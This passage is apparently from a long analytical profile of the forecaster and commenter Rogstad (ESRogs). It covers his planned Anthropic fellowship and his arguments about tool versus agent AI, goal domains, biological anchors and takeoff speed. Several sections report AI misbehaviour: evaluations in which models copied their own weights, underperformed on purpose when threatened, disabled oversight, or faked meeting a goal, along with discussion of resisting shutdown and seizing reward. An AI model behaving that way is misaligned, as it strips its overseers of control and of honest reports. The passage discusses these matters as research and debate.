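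Neither Rogstad nor Critch seems to have replied publicly. The closest thing to a reply may be *What to Expect from SFC*, an update by Ashkie about Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company he runs. According to SFF's announcement, the update's subjects include "how SFC relates to risk and autonomy" and improvements to tools and processes. These are close to Habryka's complaints, though the announcement does not mention him.

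### The Anthropic Fellows Program

According to his biography, Rogstad plans to do AI safety research himself as an Anthropic fellow in 2026. Fellows at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spend four months on an experimental project, with about $15,000 a month for computing. Mentors from the company propose ideas, and the fellows choose one and develop it with them, usually aiming to publish a paper. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 35% of fellows in past cohorts went on to work full-time at Anthropic.

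Applicants do not need a doctorate or machine learning experience, so an engineer from the cryptocurrency industry is a plausible candidate. Some of the work is close to his old job. In one project, fellows built AI agents that found ways to steal $4.6 million from smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency automatically. Other fellows studied "subliminal learning", in which one model picks up another's traits from seemingly unrelated data. For example, a model trained on number sequences from a model with a preference for owls developed the same preference. Nothing public links Rogstad to either subject.

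The fellowship could also conflict with his work for SFF. In 2026 SFF recommended about $2.2 million for METR, which tests leading companies' models for dangerous abilities. Survival and Flourishing Corp is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for getting those companies to inspect one another's security. Both efforts concern Anthropic, among other companies. It is not publicly known whether Rogstad would recuse himself from such matters during a fellowship there.

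As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public confirmation that he has started the programme, and no paper from it under his name. The lack of a paper is only weak evidence that he hasn't started, since up to a third of fellows have not published work from their fellowships, and anyone who began in September or later would still be mid-project.

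## His arguments about AI risk

Rogstad made his fullest public argument about AI under the username ESRogs, in a long comment on Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. The post, published in June 2022, lists more than 40 reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, to kill everyone. The comment almost certainly answers this post, because he began by quoting its introduction and ended by doubting that the key problems were "the ones described in the post above". His profile gives no date for the comment, but his example of a modern system was GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, which fits the weeks after the post appeared. Elsewhere under the post he called himself "a person who worked on Arbitral", misspelling the name, which is further evidence that the account is Rogstad's.

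In the line he quoted, Yudkowsky assumed that readers already accepted two ideas, "orthogonality" and "instrumental convergence". Orthogonality is the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a brilliant machine could want only paperclips. *The Orthogonality Thesis Is Not Obviously True* disputes this idea after quoting its standard wording, which calls intelligence and goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals give an agent some of the same reasons for acting. Whether a machine wants paperclips or a cure for cancer, it will do better with more money and computing power. It will also have a reason to resist being switched off, which had long worried Yudkowsky.

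People use "orthogonality" for claims of very different strength. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* separates the claim that a clever agent with strange goals is possible in theory from the claim that we should expect almost no connection between intelligence and motivation. Rogstad wrote that he was persuaded by some forms of both ideas but doubted that they would matter much for the AI systems people would actually build.

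### Prediction and agency

Rogstad started with a guess that GPT-3 and the human brain both get their power from pattern recognition and compression. GPT-3 learned by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text. According to predictive processing, a theory of the brain, people learn in a similar way by predicting what their senses will report. Good prediction requires compression. For example, someone who knows that the sun rises every morning doesn't need to remember each sunrise. Rogstad guessed that the analogy between GPT-3 and the brain was "true and deep", and said he would love to hear arguments against this.

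If he was right, planning and goal-seeking are a thin layer on top of the smart part of a system. He compared them to writing prompts for a language model, a set of fairly simple tricks for getting the smart part to do something useful. A programmer can build a basic agent this way, with nearly all the knowledge in the model. A short program, perhaps a page of code, prompts the model for the next step towards a goal, carries it out, sends the result back to the model and repeats the process.

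Rogstad admitted that a superintelligent agent with a simple loop would still be very scary. But if agency is a separate part, people can leave it out. He suggested getting as much work as possible from passive predictors and avoiding "closed-loop, open-ended, free-rein agents", meaning systems that repeatedly act and respond to the results, with few limits and no person involved between steps. He imagined something like the AI services proposed by the researcher Eric Drexler, each doing a limited job. Since nobody knew how to give a superintelligent agent the right goals or make it accept correction, it might be easier not to build one.

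He wondered whether he was just repeating the old case for "Oracle AI" or for "Tool AI", which helps people without acting for itself. He largely was, but GPT-3 had made the case more plausible because it was a powerful general system that only continued text.

One reply agreed that learning by prediction drives both GPT-3 and the brain's model of the world, but said this does not make them the same, since many algorithms could fit that description. That seems a fair limit on the analogy, because even if prediction explains most of what people know, it may not explain how they decide what to think about next.

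### What a goal is about

His second argument concerns the agents that people build anyway. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI might neither love nor hate you, but could use your atoms for something else. Rogstad answered that this applies only to an AI whose goal is about atoms. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, chooses moves to win the current game, not to win as many games as possible over time. He thought engineers could make it vastly better at Go without giving it any reason to break into other computers for more processing power, because it has no model of a world that contains computers.

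He used the term "orthogonality squared" for the idea that an agent's intelligence, its goal and the domain of that goal (the things the goal is about) can all vary separately.

His example was a game of chess against AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program. You would lose at chess, but you might win if you were secretly playing a different game, in which the winner is whoever has more pawns after ten moves. AlphaZero may give up a pawn to bring its other pieces out faster, and you can take the pawn without caring what happens to your king. If you have eight pawns to its seven after ten moves, you win your game, and AlphaZero goes on to win at chess. Rogstad claimed only that you would have a chance, since pawns are useful to AlphaZero too.

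Rogstad was answering an idea from one of Yudkowsky's Arbital articles, that a sufficiently capable agent makes no mistakes you could predict, so if you think you see a flaw in its plan, you are probably wrong. He accepted this only for the things the agent is trying to achieve. He argued that when its goal and yours barely overlap, both of you can get what you want, and neither needs to turn the other off first.

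The example depends heavily on the secret game being decided at the tenth move. If it were about who had more pawns at the end, your chances would be much worse, because a player who is winning at chess usually gets to decide which pawns survive. Human interests look more like this longer game. People need land, food and energy for as long as they live. An agent with no interest in people could still use those up, so different goals are safe together only while neither side needs what the other is using.

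Rogstad also argued that whether something is an agent depends on its surroundings. He wrote that he would stop being "very agent-y" in outer space without a suit. Similarly, AlphaGo connected to a chess board would not be formidable until someone retrained it. So a superintelligent program could be an agent in one environment and harmless in ours.

He added a "giant caveat" that abstractions are leaky. Engineers can only train a Go program to get a good score from particular software on particular hardware, and the difference between that and the ideal game can produce clever and unexpected behaviour. For example, if a bug recorded a win whenever the opponent's program crashed, training would reward causing crashes. Rogstad expected such failures to look like a short circuit, and thought it much less likely that the system would suddenly start to care about the whole universe.

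He also expected people to build far more real-world agents than a random choice among possible programs would produce, because such agents are useful. He thought that the more widely people trained these agents to act in the world, or in a realistic simulation of it, the closer people would come to a "potentially superintelligently lethal" problem. He concluded that people should worry a great deal about open-ended agents in the real world, and less about intelligence or agents in general.

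This is a good argument about AlphaGo, but less reassuring about more general systems. An agent has a reason to seek resources outside its goal's domain if it knows that its success depends on them. AlphaGo needs electricity but has no information about it, whereas a model trained on much of the internet has learned about power stations and off switches. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky described an AI that might kill everyone to control its own reward signal for ever. That goal is as narrow as winning at Go, since it concerns a number in a computer, but people can unplug the computer, so an AI that short-circuits its reward could be very dangerous.

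Rogstad could reply that such an AI would have to want a high reward in the distant future, not just on its present task, and that training would not necessarily produce that desire. This point is the hardest to settle because developers shape what the system ends up wanting only indirectly, through the training they choose.

### Would people leave the agents out?

Yudkowsky's post already contained an objection to Rogstad's plan. If all you want is an object that does nothing dangerous, he wrote, "you could try a sponge", but a sponge will not stop another laboratory from building something deadly six months later. He thought someone would have to use AI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building unsafe AGI. He also thought no AI weak enough to be safe could do this. So even if Rogstad was right about passive predictors, his plan would still need a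 reason for everyone to stop there.

Another commenter, Jonathan Paulson, asked why a superhuman AI would pursue goals so single-mindedly when people don't. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that every step towards such systems would bring their makers money, fame and promotions, at least until the catastrophic accidents began. Byrnes was less pessimistic than Yudkowsky about the technical side, and thought a moderately goal-directed AGI could probably be both powerful and open to correction.

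Others in the thread were more hopeful. The commenter Vika thought an agreement among Western laboratories not to build AGI was difficult but feasible, especially after a frightening accident. Another, DaemonicSigil, suggested having an AI write design software for molecular machines, which people would check piece by piece and then use to make their own designs. Yudkowsky had been demanding that someone name a plan of this kind, and called it "already a huge victory" that he had to think about it for more than five seconds. When asked whether a narrow AI could write the software, DaemonicSigil knew of no reason why not and much preferred that version, which is close to what Rogstad wanted. But DaemonicSigil admitted that the original plan assumed, without proof, that an AI could be good enough to write the software and still too weak to manipulate the people checking it.

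Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes a more damaging objection. Branwen argues that agents will beat tools because they are worth more economically, since they can act, and are more intelligent, since they can choose what to look up, which software to use and what new data to collect. Suppose two systems contain the same language model and someone asks each why a program crashes. One reads the code and guesses, while the other runs the program, reads the error message and tries a repair. The second will find more faults, although the only difference between them is a simple loop.

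Rogstad could therefore be right that the agent layer is simple but wrong that people can easily do without it. Its simplicity counts against his plan, since anyone with access to a good predictor can add the layer. He had raised a similar concern in an older comment as ESRogs, asking whether a second group copying an AI project would skimp on alignment if it was not essential to the system's everyday performance.

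### The arguments after the spread of agents

Developers have moved beyond passive predictors, roughly as Branwen predicted. Chai and Railton write in *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) that AI development and deployment increasingly rely on systems that can act on the world, because agency gives these systems and their users capacities that passive systems lack.

Rogstad's description of how such agents would work has held up better. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes language-model agents as a learned core, trained to predict, joined to ordinary software that turns its outputs into actions. This closely matches his idea of a simple layer on top of the smart part. The paper lists oversight as one advantage of the split, since some of the control is in software that people wrote. But it contrasts this design with the brain, where prediction is embedded in layers of control that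 adjust to the results of action. If that is right, his analogy between GPT-3 and the brain was weaker than he thought. The split may blur as developers train the core to carry out long tasks, because some of the planning then moves into the part that people understand least.

The evidence on goal domains is mixed. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment in a simulated workplace that fits the short-circuiting Rogstad described. An agent could not find a particular user, so it invented a shortcut that made it seem to have met its goal. But the paper also cites 2024 tests in which models tried to copy their own weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned), performed badly on purpose when threatened with having knowledge removed, or disabled oversight that stood in the way of a goal. The tests were designed to see whether such behaviour was possible, so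 they are poor evidence of how common it is in ordinary use. Still, nobody had given these models goals about all the atoms in the universe, and the tests show that a system with a limited task can interfere with the people supervising it. This makes instrumental convergence look more relevant than Rogstad suggested.

Researchers still propose building AI that is not an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that nobody yet knows how to set an agent's goals to avoid unwanted behaviour, and proposes a "Scientist AI" meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Such an AI would face the same competition from agents, so it would probably need regulation, or a use in which people value reliability more than independence.

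Rogstad does not seem to have publicly restated or withdrawn his 2022 argument. Around late 2022, he was still sceptical of theories about ideal agents. He asked the mathematician Scott Garrabrant whether real AI systems would be "updateless", meaning they would follow the plan they would have chosen before seeing any evidence. Rogstad thought it plausible that real systems were as far from being updateless as they were from pursuing a goal perfectly. Garrabrant agreed that learned systems would probably not be updateless by the time people lost control of them, but thought that systems able to understand and modify themselves might soon become so.

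In a comment from about mid-2024, ESRogs was more cautious about passive systems. He suggested training a model to estimate mathematical quantities from incomplete arguments, the kind of system he had recommended building in 2022, but added that people would then have to worry about whether the model was "deceiving you". He thought the idea would still reduce the problem a bit, so this was hardly a change of mind. His planned fellowship at Anthropic doesn't show one either.

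### Using biology to estimate timelines

In a shorter comment, Rogstad, posting as ESRogs, defended "biological anchors", a way of forecasting when AI will transform the world. Forecasters estimate how much computation a human brain performs, or how much evolution needed to produce one, and ask when computers will be able to do as much. Judging by the details he mentions, he was almost certainly commenting on Yudkowsky's December 2021 article attacking such forecasts. When another commenter allowed that the anchors were useful for one very narrow purpose, Rogstad asked why they were not "just useful directly".

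He agreed that a figure for the brain cannot give a date for AGI, because AI software may use computation much more or less efficiently than a brain does, and its efficiency changes over time. But he argued that people can put a probability distribution on that efficiency too, and that someone who had no idea whether AGI was one year or 10,000 years away should learn a great deal from the two biological figures.

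How much research on the brain's computation reduces the total uncertainty depends on how uncertain you are about the relative efficiency of AI. Suppose you are uncertain about the brain's computation by a factor of 10^5 in either direction, and about relative efficiency by a factor of 10^3. If the two errors are independent, the total uncertainty is √(5² + 3²), or about 5.8, orders of magnitude. Research that cuts the first uncertainty to a factor of 10 brings the total down to √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2, which is a large improvement. But if the uncertainty about efficiency is a factor of 10^30, the same research only reduces the total from 30.4 to 30.0.

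These invented figures show what the two men needed to settle. Rogstad was right that an estimate can be useful without being a bound. Yudkowsky's criticism is strong only if the uncertainty about how brains differ from AI software outweighs everything else.

### Smooth or sudden progress

In another short comment, Rogstad discussed whether AI will advance steadily or in a sudden leap. The comment appears on his profile between the other two, so he probably wrote it between December 2021 and June 2022, though it is uncertain which post he was responding to. In his model, progress depends on how "lumpy" the available discoveries are and how much total effort goes into finding them, and it should be smoother when more people are working. Someone had objected that small start-ups sometimes succeed where large companies fail. Rogstad answered that progress does look jumpier in a narrow field,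 but that a project rivalling the rest of the world would have to be worth trillions of dollars, and no start-up had yet reached even one trillion in under a decade.

He also thought that real projects involve many fiddly details, so one brilliant insight is only one of many contributions to the result. Suppose each advance adds 10 points to a system's performance on average, with a standard deviation of 5, or 50% of the average. With 25 independent advances, the average total is 250 points and the standard deviation is 5 × √25 = 25, or only 10% of that average.

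This argument depends heavily on the advances being independent. If they have a common cause, such as a new method that improves all of them, luck does not average out in the same way. With a correlation of 0.2 between each pair, the spread for 25 advances is about 24%, and no number of further advances would bring it below about 22%. AI that speeds up AI research could be such a cause. Rogstad called the matter "an open empirical question" and accepted that discoveries might be lumpy enough to produce a leap even with enormous investment.

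In early 2023, ESRogs replied to someone who found the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 less revolutionary than the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. He said this was to be expected from a smaller increase in scale. He then corrected his figures using Anthropic's estimate that computation had grown about 250-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and another 50-fold from GPT-3 to the best models of 2023.

That spring he also commented on a proposal to limit the growth of computing power for AI training to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. He wanted a limit slightly faster than Moore's law, the rough rule that computing power doubles every two years, because otherwise unused computing power would build up and someone could later use it all at once. Another user, Hoagy, pointed out that 0.2 orders of magnitude a year means doubling every 18 months. The proposal therefore already did what Rogstad wanted, allowing 100-fold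 growth over ten years, against 32-fold under Moore's law. Rogstad then noticed that Moore's law might be a poor guide, because AI could help to design better chips. Lukas Gloor replied that it might be easier to stop people from exploiting a stock of unused computing power than to solve alignment in a hurry. On that view, some risk of a later jump could be worth accepting in return for more time.
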